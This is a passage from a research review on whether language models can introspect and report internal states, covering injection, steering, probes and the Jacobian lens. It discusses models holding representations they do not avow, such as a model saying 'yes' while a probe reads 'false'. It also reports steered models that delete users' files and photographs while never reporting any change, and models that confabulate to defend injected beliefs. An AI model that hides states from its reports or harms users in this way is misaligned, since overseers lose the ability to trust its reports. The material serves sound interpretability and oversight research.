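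Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, for manipulation through the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B called real injections "injection" 40.2 per cent of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6 per cent. It called most of the gaslight trials normal. Other models and wordings produced different errors, but none reliably distinguished the two kinds of manipulation. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to irregularity in general. They accept that training could probably teach a model to tell the two apart, but argue that this would not establish the second-order computation they require for strong introspection.

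For the avowal-gap account, the source of a state matters less than its content. A woman can know that she is thinking about her sister without knowing whether a photograph or a chance association prompted the thought. Similarly, a model that couldn't tell an injected concept from a suggested one might still report the concept correctly. The gaslight trials are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models detect interventions than against the claim that they can report what their activations contain. The "apple" guesses that Lederman and Mahowald report are a more serious problem for the second claim.

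### Disowning a word

In another experiment, Lindsey asks the model about an earlier state, as in the cake case. He shows it a sentence unrelated to bread, asks what word comes to mind, and fills in "bread" as its reply before it can answer. He then asks whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident, and it normally says it was an accident.

He repeats the trial but injects "bread" while the model reads the sentence, before the reply appears. Opus 4.1 then disowns the word less often and may make up a reason why bread came to mind. Injecting an unrelated word doesn't have this effect, nor does injecting "bread" after the reply. Since the text stays the same, the model's answer must depend partly on its earlier activations, and not only on rereading the text.

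The result shows that at least some models can base an answer on an earlier state, as the cake model would have to do if a researcher asked how it represented the statement "just now". However, the earlier state in this result seems to be something like a plan to say a word. The cake model's plan was to say "yes", and it did. If the researcher asked whether it had meant to, it would presumably say that it had. She would learn about the plan from that answer, but not about the truth representation that conflicted with it.

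The best layer for this experiment was only slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, whereas detection of injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms for reporting on themselves. Success at one kind of report is therefore a poor guide to success at another. Even within the detection task, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". None of these experiments shows how well it would do with judgements of truth.

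### From a noun to a judgement

The concept "bread" is neither true nor false. To represent the statement about 450°F as false, a model has to represent the statement and connect that representation to something that marks it as false. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected "truth" as one of their nine concepts, and their reading at layer 62 picked it out 86 per cent of the time under the most favourable prompt. But they made the vector from requests to talk about truth, so it encodes truth as a topic and does not mark any particular statement as true.

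An injected concept is also foreign to its context, which may be why the model can detect it. Lindsey suggests that the model compares its activations with what it would expect in the context. The cake model's truth representation arises as the model reads about cakes, so it fits the context. Even if the model has complete access to this representation, it should answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. Even a flawless anomaly detector could therefore be useless for finding a contrary belief.

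Suppose that the model nevertheless said, "I detect a thought that 450°F is wrong." It would have reported the content without avowing it, as people do with intrusive thoughts. A woman may keep thinking that she left the gas on, although she clearly remembers turning it off. She can report the thought at once, without inferring it from her behaviour, and sincerely deny that the gas is on. In Moran's terms, she attributes the thought to herself but doesn't endorse it. Such a report from the model would show that it didn't know of the state only by inference, but it might still be unable to assert, as its own view, that 450°F is wrong.

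Adding a truth vector could also change how often the model reports an injection, regardless of the statement the injection concerns. Macar and colleagues compared the concepts that Gemma detected well with those it detected badly, and found that the two groups differed partly along one direction. The logit lens associates one end of this direction with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". A truth vector may overlap with this direction, so the researcher would have to measure the overlap before drawing any conclusion from the reports.

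Failures are no easier to interpret. Gemma's detection rate of 10.8 per cent and Qwen's shift of a tenth of a percentage point both looked like almost no access until the experimenters altered the model or the prompt. If a single question failed to elicit a report of a truth representation, that would not show that the model was unable to report it.

### An experiment on one statement

The experiment that would bear most directly on the cake case shifts the truth representation of one statement and leaves the text unchanged. It could run like this:

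1. The researcher makes a truth vector, pointing from "false" to "true", out of statements on many subjects, so that it doesn't encode a topic.
2. She shows the model five statements that it normally accepts, one of which says that the usual oven temperature for a cake is 350°F. While the model reads that statement, she subtracts a multiple of the truth vector from its activations. She chooses the multiple so that the probe's output matches its output for an ordinary false statement, and goes no further.
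3. She stops the intervention before asking anything.
4. In separate runs, she asks whether the statement is true (a first-order report), asks whether the model represented it as true or false while reading it (a second-order report), and has the model write the code for the oven.
5. She runs the same questions on sham trials, on trials with a random vector of the same length, and on trials in which she shifts a different statement.

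The words are the same on every trial, so general knowledge about baking predicts the same answers throughout. Any reliable difference from the sham trials has to come from the altered activations. If the intervention merely inclined the model to answer "false", it would affect the answers about all five statements. The researcher should also record the margins behind the answers, since an effect as small as the one in Qwen would never show up in the printed words.

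| First-order report | Second-order report | Oven code | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The model can avow the content |
| Changes | Stays the same | Changes | The model can avow the content but can't describe how it represented the statement |
| Stays the same | Changes | Either | The model can describe the state without avowing its content |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes | The content guides action and is missing from both reports |
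| Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | The model makes little use of the pattern that the probe reads |

Only the fourth outcome resembles the state an avowal-gap account describes, and the researcher would still have to vary her questions before calling the content "not elicitable". In the first outcome, the second-order report adds little, because the model could reach it just by considering the oven temperature.

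The planted state would still be foreign, however carefully the researcher matched its strength. She could get round this by working with the original cake model, which says "yes" to 450°F while the probe reads "false", and removing its own state instead of adding one. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, she replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h − m)w

where m is the midpoint between the average values of w·h for true and for false statements. The new activations then lie halfway between "true" and "false" along that direction and are otherwise unchanged. Suppose the model says "I represent that statement as false" on 30 per cent of ordinary trials and on 5 per cent after the removal. Its report would then depend on a state that it had formed by itself. If it never says so in either condition, the experiment can't show that the report draws on the state, and the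 researcher has to look at the margins or change the question.

No published experiment appears to have combined these parts for a truth value. Lindsey mentions that later work could inject representations of propositional statements. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, comes closest, but manipulates the topic of a request rather than the truth of a statement. Ou asked six reasoning models to write a haiku about, say, a cellphone. While a model processed the end of the prompt, Ou added the pattern that the same model forms when it is about to write about a quark, across a band of layers. Ou stopped the intervention before the model began to reply.

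The models then misreported the request in the prompt. When asked to quote it word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. In the four models whose poems Ou could score, 95 of 96 poems were about the injected topic. Even when the prompt repeated the real topic, fewer than 5 per cent of the poems kept to it. The models showed no sign of noticing an intervention, and some attributed the conflict to the user changing his mind.

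Ou tested reports about the prompt, which are neither claims about baking nor descriptions of the model's own activations. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 sometimes described an injected concept as an intrusion, whereas Ou's models adopted the injected topic and defended it as the user's own. If a shift in a truth representation worked the same way, the model would say that 350°F is wrong and give reasons, avowing the content without detecting anything. The pattern that a probe reads could then affect what the model says, and the cake model's "yes" would need a more specific explanation, such as training that suppresses this one answer.

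## Signals that probes find and models do not report, before and after training

In the injection experiments, open-weight models usually denied that anything had happened to them, and a strict criterion explained many of these denials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested how much such answers reveal about a model's activations, using over 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters.

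### Altered activations and constant answers

Each measurement starts with an ordinary test question, such as a school arithmetic problem. Ferrara runs the model on it once normally, then alters one internal component, for example by scaling the activations at one layer, and asks the model whether its computation has changed. On sham trials, Ferrara leaves the model unaltered.

Another control is a random perturbation that should disturb the model's output as much as the real intervention does, so that a model gets no credit for noticing general disruption. A further control, the text-only observer, is a separate copy of the model that sees only the visible text. It shows how much an outsider could infer.

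The models' answers separated real interventions from shams with an AUROC of about 0.5007. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC depends only on the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

A score of 0.5007 therefore means about one extra "yes" in every 700 trials with a real intervention. Because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, Ferrara also ruled out any advantage above 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Some replies contained no usable answer, and counting them as "no" instead of dropping them made the tiny measured advantage negative.

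This tight limit comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison across all eight models has only 508 pairs and is much less precise. The limit also applies only to the models' answers, not to what they could detect. The woman listening for a faint tone, when she used a very strict criterion, said "yes" to 1 tone in 100 and 1 blank trial in 1,000. Her answers would have an AUROC of only 0.5045, though she would be right 71 per cent of the time in a forced choice. Ferrara's two main models gave similarly lopsided answers. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B always said "no", while Mistral-7B said "yes" on about 95 per cent of real trials and 90 per cent of sham trials.

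The models' activations did contain information about whether a trial was real or sham. Linear probes at the layer of the intervention distinguished the two with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral-7B. A few layers later, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. Because the probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, they don't show how much of this information had reached the position where the answer begins.

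Some models also responded to other disturbances. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 38 per cent of trials with a random perturbation, but on only 7 per cent with the real intervention and 5 per cent of sham trials. Ferrara takes the higher rate as a response to disruption in general. The difference suggests that the null result is specific to the kind of intervention.

Ferrara is open about which parts of the design the study completed.

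| Part of the design | What the study did |
|---|---|
| Sham trials | Completed, with the same test questions on real and sham trials |
| Random perturbation with an equal effect on the output | Matched within about 1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B; about 40 per cent too strong for Mistral-7B; matched for size but not effect in the other six models |
| Text-only observer | Used only the weakest of three planned versions, an untrained copy of the same model |
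| Asking what the change had removed | Not scored, because the altered components had no known meaning |
| Unprompted reports | Produced no usable pairs of trials |
| A delay before the question | Not carried out |

The gaps matter less for a negative result, because answers that do no better than sham trials fail the easiest test. A positive result would have needed the stronger controls to count as introspection.

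### Whether a change in confidence is a report

In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but the confidence it gave averaged 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on real ones. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara singled out this estimate as the largest of eight, so it may be somewhat inflated.

A model that is 62 per cent sure that nothing has changed leaves a 38 per cent chance that something has, compared with 14 per cent on a sham trial. On Mele's view that belief comes in degrees, this looks like a report of a suspicion, much as Edna could say that Ed is probably faithful but that she has her doubts. The 62 per cent is part of the model's answer, whereas the margin behind Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES was visible only to someone who could inspect its output probabilities.

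But the model still answers that nothing happened. A listener who hears "no, 0.62" once can't tell that 0.62 is low for the model without comparing it with many other answers. She would then be using the number as evidence, much as the coughing man's family might use his pause before he says that it's nothing, even though he hasn't told them that he is ill.

The lower confidence may not be about the intervention, because injections can make models less certain in general, as they did when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked about snakes' eyelids. A researcher could check this by altering the activations in the same way and asking how confident the model is in an unrelated answer. If that confidence fell just as far, the original drop would reflect a general disturbance.

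So the confidence counts as a report only in the thin sense that the model's words carry information about the state, although the model does not avow the content. Calling the content "not elicitable" is still unsafe, because an ordinary follow-up question brought out part of the signal.

### A pain direction that changes choices

Scaled activations have no particular content for a model to avow. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a more meaningful state, a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in models' activations. This direction separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they answered neutral questions. The models then had to say what had changed, choosing between pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push and nothing.

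Steering also alters the text a model writes, so the model might infer its state from its own answer. To measure this, Ferrara asked the model about each transcript twice, once with the steering direction re-applied to the earlier text and once without it. A correct report that appears only with the direction present must depend on the altered activations.

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models almost never reported pain. Ferrara tested 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, with 120 trials in each, and 35 produced no reports of pain. In the other, Llama named pain on 4 trials with the direction and 3 without it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent when only the altered text was available.

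Keeping the direction active during the question made little difference at the usual dose, where the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 38 per cent of reports about itself, but also in 38 per cent of its judgements of the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so the steering was affecting whatever it wrote. Training the smaller Qwen model not to deny having feelings didn't help either. With one wording, it then chose the unemotional push on over 90 per cent of trials of every kind, including shams.

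The pain direction affected the models' choices. In one task, the largest model could press a button that deleted a user's photographs or one that turned on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs on sham trials, but it did so on 80 per cent of trials with the pain direction, 29 per cent with a sadness direction and 23 per cent with a random one. In a similar task, Ferrara asked the model afterwards whether anything had changed. It never reported a change in 1,212 trials with the pain direction, including 373 in which it had just made a harmful choice.

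This is close to the pattern an avowal-gap theorist looks for, in which a state guides action and is missing from reports. But part of the steering's effect on choices was evidently to push the model towards whichever option came first. In the similar task, the model deleted a user's files on 67 per cent of trials when the harmful button was described first and on 9 per cent when it was described second.

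It's also unclear that "pain" was the right answer. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the direction made it write words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and it never mentioned physical pain. If the state is closer to self-reproach, the list of options didn't contain a good name for it. But a missing option can't explain why the models usually said that nothing had changed. Either way, the state isn't a belief, since pain and self-reproach are feelings, and a model can fail to report a feeling without contradicting anything it says.

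Ferrara also had an unsteered copy of each model read the steered answers as if someone else had written them. At the highest dose, the copy identified pain in 15 to 79 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. An outsider could therefore infer more from the text than the steered model reported about itself. Dr. Androvna is in a similar position before she rereads her own letters, because her sister would draw a conclusion from them that she hasn't yet drawn herself.

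### Teaching a model to report

None of these failures shows that a model would still be unable to report a state after training. Researchers usually test this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while keeping the original weights fixed.

In the study of altered activations, Ferrara trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 400 interventions and 400 shams. Before training, the model always answered "no". Afterward, it correctly classified all 100 new interventions and all 100 new shams. But these interventions replaced the activations on the first three tokens with a random direction, while the tests behind the 0.5007 result scaled existing activations. The success shows that Ferrara's procedure can register a correct report, but not that the model could learn to report the scaling it had missed.

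The pain experiment is more informative because the state was the same before and after training. Ferrara trained the models on 80 tasks and tested them on 40 others. The text was the same whether or not the direction was active, so the models could find the right answer only in their activations. The trained models named the injected state correctly on every test task, while untrained models named none of the three emotions on the same transcripts. The trained models were also almost always right when asked a first-person question that was not used in training.

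The models had learned a narrow skill, though. Ferrara trained new adapters on six directions, including pain, fear and joy, and tested them on five others. Qwen reported the trained directions perfectly but named the new ones correctly at most 6 per cent of the time with the wording used in training. It called sadness "pain" every time and anger "fear" 70 per cent of the time, using the name of the nearest trained direction in both cases. Llama got none of the new ones right. Training had never rewarded the names of the new states, so the models may have detected these states but avoided labels they had learned not to use. Under the first-person wording, Qwen did name anger correctly in 51 per cent of trials.

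Models trained on a broader set of concepts could report many more of them. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8 per cent of injections. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5 per cent and named the right concept in 71.2 per cent of cases, while the weakest detected 43.3 per cent. No model reported an injection on trials without one.

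These detectors respond to particular directions rather than to any disturbance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa extracted concept vectors by several other methods and scaled them to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected most of them when they pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, and almost none when they didn't. It also rejected 94 per cent of random vectors, which its training had included alongside the real concepts. Ferrara's trained Qwen model reported every random direction it received. The internal events that a trained model reports depend heavily on what its trainers rewarded.

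In the study described earlier, Plunkett and colleagues had models report the random weights that guided their choices of flats and holidays. Training the models to explain their choices made these reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including some that the models had not learned through fine-tuning. The models may have become better at using information they already had, or at understanding what they were being asked. Memorising which numbers to recite for each trained choice would not have improved their reports on other decisions.

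### Behaviour first and accurate reports later

All these models were trained to give reports, but Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that accurate reports can also appear when training rewards only the model's choices.

They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 invented people. Each person has five hidden weights for some kind of object, drawn at random from −100 to 100 and then rescaled so that the strongest is 100 or −100. The value of an object x is

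U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the object's value on feature i, pᵢ is the person's weight for that feature, and the fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine and has a weight of −100 for noise and −40 for price. A quiet, expensive machine with scaled values of 0.2 and 0.9 is worth −20 − 36 = −56. A noisy, cheap one with values of 0.7 and 0.1 is worth −70 − 4 = −74. The model should choose the quiet one. The training examples contain only choices like this and never state the weights.

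In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. They compared three sets of numbers: the weights they had set, the weights that best explained the model's choices, and the weights it reported. The reports are faithful to the extent that the last two sets correlate. Since the weights they set are random, the model can't report faithfully by guessing from common sense.

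| Qwen3-32B during training | Correlation of choices with the set weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model already chose much as Gregor would but gave a poor account of what it was doing. By checkpoint 3,000, its choices had improved a little and its account had improved greatly.

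Atkinson and colleagues think that the learned preferences moved to earlier layers. When they removed the adapter's weights layer by layer, the later version's choices and reports changed five or six layers earlier than those of the earlier version. They also trained small additional adapters, each for one new person, on top of both versions. In the earlier version, choices depended most on layer 49 of 64 and reports on layer 38, and information that enters at layer 49 comes too late for a process at layer 38 to use. In the later version, both depended most on layer 38.

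An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 layers, the model never learned to report its weights accurately. Its reports became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when they trained only later layers. The researchers don't know why the preferences move in the larger model, and they present their explanation of the reports as a hypothesis.

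Between the two checkpoints, the model is the closest known case of a system with a state that guides its behaviour but that it can't yet report. In the strategic games described earlier, the probes found estimates that hardly affected the models' moves, and in the pain study the researcher added the state from outside. Here the state formed in training and controlled most of the model's choices. When the researchers asked directly for the weights behind those choices, the model gave different ones, although nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to hide them. Later it could report the right weights without having been trained to.

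The case still falls short of an unconscious belief in several ways. The tendency to avoid noisy washing machines on Gregor's behalf is a preference, not a belief, and it belongs to a character. The model is also mistaken about what causes its choices, so its mistake is more like the stocking shoppers' than Ann's. There is no sign that it has a motive for getting the weights wrong.

The figures in the table come from immediate answers. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same model reason before answering, its reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training, with no early collapse. This was a single run, but it suggests that some ordinary question could have elicited the weights that the model did not report at checkpoint 1,000. Similarly, players of the Iowa gambling task seemed unable to explain their choices until Maia and McClelland asked them better questions.

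It also matters how the reasoning helped. The model might have imagined several choices between washing machines and worked out the weights from them. It would then have learned of its preference much as Androvna learns of her belief from her letters, although an outsider would have had to run the model to get the same evidence.

The delay is also not universal. In Google's Gemma 4 models, faithful reports either developed together with the choices or never developed. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports negatively correlated with their choices. A consistently reversed report still carries information, as with the model that attached the letters A and B to the wrong verdicts. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation of the reversal.

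### Two readings of success after training

When training makes a model report a state accurately, the state may have been available to self-report all along. In that case, training only lowered the model's threshold for reporting it, taught the model what the question meant, or removed a habit of denial. Alternatively, training may have created a connection between the state and the model's reports that did not exist before.

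Several results favour the view that models already had a route from these signals to their reports before training. The explanatory document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt made "yes" far more likely on injection trials without changing any weights, so at least part of the route must have existed already. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained could name hundreds of concepts, including ones that never appeared in the training data. A few hundred examples seem unlikely to have created separate routes for concepts they didn't include. The improvement that Plunkett and colleagues found on untrained decisions also supports this view.

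But accurate reports after training are easy to get, even if the model had no access to the state before. Suppose a linear probe can read a state from the activations h just before the output matrix. An engineer could make the model report that state by changing one row of the matrix, so that

new logit for "yes" = old logit for "yes" + k(w·h + b)

where w and b come from the probe. If k is large enough, the model says "yes" whenever the probe does. This would work for any state a linear probe can read at that point, including one that the model had never used for anything. The result would be a probe that happens to give its output in words. An adapter could learn something equivalent, and Ferrara's narrow pain reporters behave as if they had.

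The argument also limits what a truth probe can show about the strongest grade, which requires that a state stay unreportable even after training. A truth representation is by definition a pattern that a probe can read. If the probe works near the output, someone can always train or build a reporter for the representation, so it can't meet that requirement. The grade could apply only if no such probe could find the state, or if the grade limited the kind of training allowed.

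Even a failed attempt at training would need careful checking. Ferrara first trained Llama to answer with a letter from a shuffled list of states, and it never learned to. When it could answer with the state's name, it reported all six trained directions perfectly, so the difficulty lay in the answer format.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's account of how detection works falls between the two readings. In the trained Gemma model, injected concepts start as different directions, which later layers gradually turn towards a common one that leads to the answer "yes". The untrained model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way, and a single linear rule predicts the result almost as well as in the trained model. But the direction the untrained model's changes end up in doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. The researchers conclude that training "retargets a pre-existing" computation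 instead of building a new one.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that training may instead leave the route to report where it was and move the state to a place where that route can use it. This fits neither of the two simple explanations, because training would have changed both the state and the model's ability to report it.

The readings differ in which grades of inaccessibility apply to the untrained model. If the state was available all along, it was only unsaid before training. A researcher could add at most that her own questions hadn't elicited it, and a better prompt might have. If training built the route from the state to the report, no ordinary question could have elicited the state before, so "not elicitable" correctly describes the untrained model. The same is true if the route existed but led elsewhere, or if it couldn't yet reach the state, unless the model could have reported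 the state by reasoning aloud.

Both readings rule out the strongest grade, because the model reports the state after training. Neither supports "known only by inference" in the pain experiment, because the text was identical on every trial and an outsider could not have inferred the state from it.

To find out which reading is right, a researcher should first try to elicit the report without changing any weights, by varying the wording, giving worked examples and allowing time to reason. She could then train one copy of the model to report the state and another to report something arbitrary, such as whether the activations fall above the median along a random direction. If both copies learn equally fast, the speed of learning is no evidence that the state was available before training. If the first copy needs far fewer examples, and can also report similar states left out of its training,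 it becomes more likely that the state was already available.

### Coming to acknowledge a belief

The same question arises when people change their minds about themselves. Suppose that Ann, after months of talking about her recovery, tells a friend, "I'm dying. I think I always knew." Her friend will probably think Ann is admitting a belief she already had. The remark fits her earlier behaviour, and Ann may remember moments when she almost had the thought and changed the subject. Such memories are some evidence that the belief was accessible to her.

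Suppose a man wears a blood-pressure monitor for a year and learns from its readings to tell when his pressure is high. He can now accurately report an internal state that had been affecting his body all along. But we wouldn't say he had unconsciously believed his blood pressure was high. He used the monitor to learn what to make of sensations that had previously meant nothing to him.

Most trained models resemble this man more than Ann, because their training used correct answers from an outside measurement. Qwen3-32B is more like Ann in one respect, because its reports became accurate without anyone correcting them. But it has no memory of checkpoint 1,000, so the report "I always knew" would have no more authority than the account of a researcher with the training records.

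How people act after an admission also helps show what kind of admission it was. Once Ann acknowledges that she is dying, she can openly ask her doctor how long she has, tell her sister why she should come soon, and stop making plans for next year. If she said "I'm dying" whenever her therapist asked but otherwise carried on as before, her friends would suspect that she had only learned what to say. In Moran's terms, she could attribute the belief to herself but couldn't yet avow it.

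Models trained to detect steering behave more like this second Ann. They can report the interference but cannot correct for it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, before and after training them to detect injections. After training, every model gave the wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase arose because the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong steering while the trained ones stayed fluent, but none of the models became more resistant with training.

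The same test would work on the cake model. A researcher could train it to report the probe's output on hundreds of statements about geography, medicine and history, and then ask how it represents the claim about 450°F. Suppose it answers "I represent that statement as false". If it still answers "yes" when asked about the temperature, and still writes 450°F into the oven code, it has only learned to report a signal. If it also withdraws the "yes", corrects the code and warns the next user that the cake will burn, even though the training included nothing about baking, it is treating the content as its own view. Even then, the researcher would need the oven code it wrote before the training to tell whether the model had acknowledged a belief it already held or had just acquired one.

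## The Jacobian lens as a measure of what a model is ready to say

Training a model to report a state may create the ability that the researcher wanted to test for, and even an ordinary question may change the state. She could avoid both problems by measuring what the model is ready to put into words before it says anything. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed an approximate measure of this, the Jacobian lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

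### From an activation to a ranked list of words

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each entry tells us how much one number in the final layer would change if one number at an earlier layer rose slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate these slopes for the same position in the text and for every later one, because a model may not use a content until several words later. They then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in pretraining:

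J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

On a single prompt, the slopes mix a general readiness to say a word with whatever the model happens to be doing with that content at the time. Averaging keeps mainly what is common to many contexts. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

readout = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the list of numbers, as the model does before its last step, and W_U is the output matrix, which scores every token. The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, leaves out J_ℓ.

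As a toy example, a model has two numbers at each position and a vocabulary of three words. At a middle layer the activation is h = (0.2, 1.4), and on average the later layers swap the two numbers, so J h = (1.4, 0.2). Rescaling changes nothing, because the root mean square of these numbers is already 1. W_U scores "false" at twice the first number, "true" at twice the second, and "oven" at the sum of the two. The scores are 2.8, 0.4 and 1.6, and softmax gives "false" about 72 per cent, "true" less than 7 per cent and "oven" about 22 per cent. The logit lens decodes h without the swap, so it would put "true" first.

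These percentages rank words by how strongly the activation would typically push the model towards saying them, now or later. They aren't the chances of each word coming next, so "false" could top the list when the model is about to print "yes".

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. They become meaningful about 38 per cent of the way through, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next word of the output. Gurnee and colleagues treat the layers in between as where the model holds contents it can use and report.

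### Why the J-space needs a sparsity condition

The lens gives each word its own direction in the activations. In the tiny model, the vectors are (0, 2) for "false", (2, 0) for "true" and (1, 1) for "oven". A real vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers, so the word vectors may span the whole activation space. If the J-space contained every linear combination of word vectors, it might contain every possible activation, and calling a truth representation "inside the J-space" would then be uninformative.

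Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse, non-negative sums, which add a few word vectors, usually no more than 25, and never subtract one. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum, and the remainder lies outside J-space. If the tiny model's sums may use only one word, the nearest sum to (0.2, 1.4) is 0.7 times the vector for "false", or (0, 1.4), which leaves (0.2, 0) outside. If they may use two words, 0.6 times the vector for "false" plus 0.2 times the vector for "oven" equals exactly (0.2, 1.4), so nothing is left outside.

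The boundary thus depends on how many words the researcher allows, a choice that Gurnee and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". They made it by comparing word vectors with random directions. In the middle layers, after about 25 words, adding another word vector typically improves the fit no more than adding a random direction would. Even with that many words, the J-space component never explains more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain.

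### What the J-space does

To test self-report, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" high. When they replaced the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

The researchers then made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping concepts along it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. The remainder's rate fell to zero when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. The results for injected thoughts were similar. A model may therefore fail to report an injected concept because too little of the vector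 lies in the part the model can report.

The model also has some control over these contents. Gurnee and colleagues told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. A concept appeared in the lens less often when they told models to ignore it than when they told them to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction.

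Silent reasoning was a harder test, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that it will find the steps of a calculation. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

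The researchers also built probes for these unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder in the same way. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, although that component usually explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent, or 6 per cent when the concept could not re-enter the J-space. Researchers could test a truth probe in the same way.

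The same content can also serve several tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a single swap from "France" to "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Swaps worked less reliably in the full test of 16 kinds of question, where the right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps failed most often where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

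### Information that the model uses but is not ready to say

Some information that a model clearly uses does not appear in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model continued them with line breaks in about the right places, so it must have been tracking line length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and an intervention that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

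When the researchers then asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the model answered 46. With the same intervention, it answered 65. The intervention also changed its answer from "F" to "S" when they asked only for the first letter of the number. The general pattern was the same across eleven passages. Results were similar for parts of speech. The model could supply an adjective where the grammar required one without "adjective" appearing in the lens, but the word did appear when the question was about the part of speech.

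In another experiment, the J-space contained information that only some tasks used. The model read passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" made the model name the wrong language and, when asked for a famous author in that language, give Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. So even if "false" appears in the lens, a researcher has to check whether the behaviour she is studying depends on it.

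The line count shows why absence from the J-space is weak evidence that information is unavailable. While the model is just writing, the count is encoded and affects the output but isn't ready for speech. A single ordinary question makes it ready. Until then the count resembles Stich's stored grammar rule, but asking a speaker about that rule doesn't bring it into her reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word vectors at each position across many layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and find answers in a passage. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working. Much competent behaviour can therefore rely on contents the model isn't ready to report, but in these tests that behaviour was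 mostly routine. Dr. Androvna's will and invitations take several steps of reasoning, and the model was ready to put into words most of the contents it used for that kind of reasoning.

### How close the experiments come to truth and lying

None of the main experiments applies the lens to a truth probe. The closest ones supply the first words of the model's answer. When those words committed Sonnet 4.5 to a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, "false" and "although" often appeared in the lens immediately afterwards. The model nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

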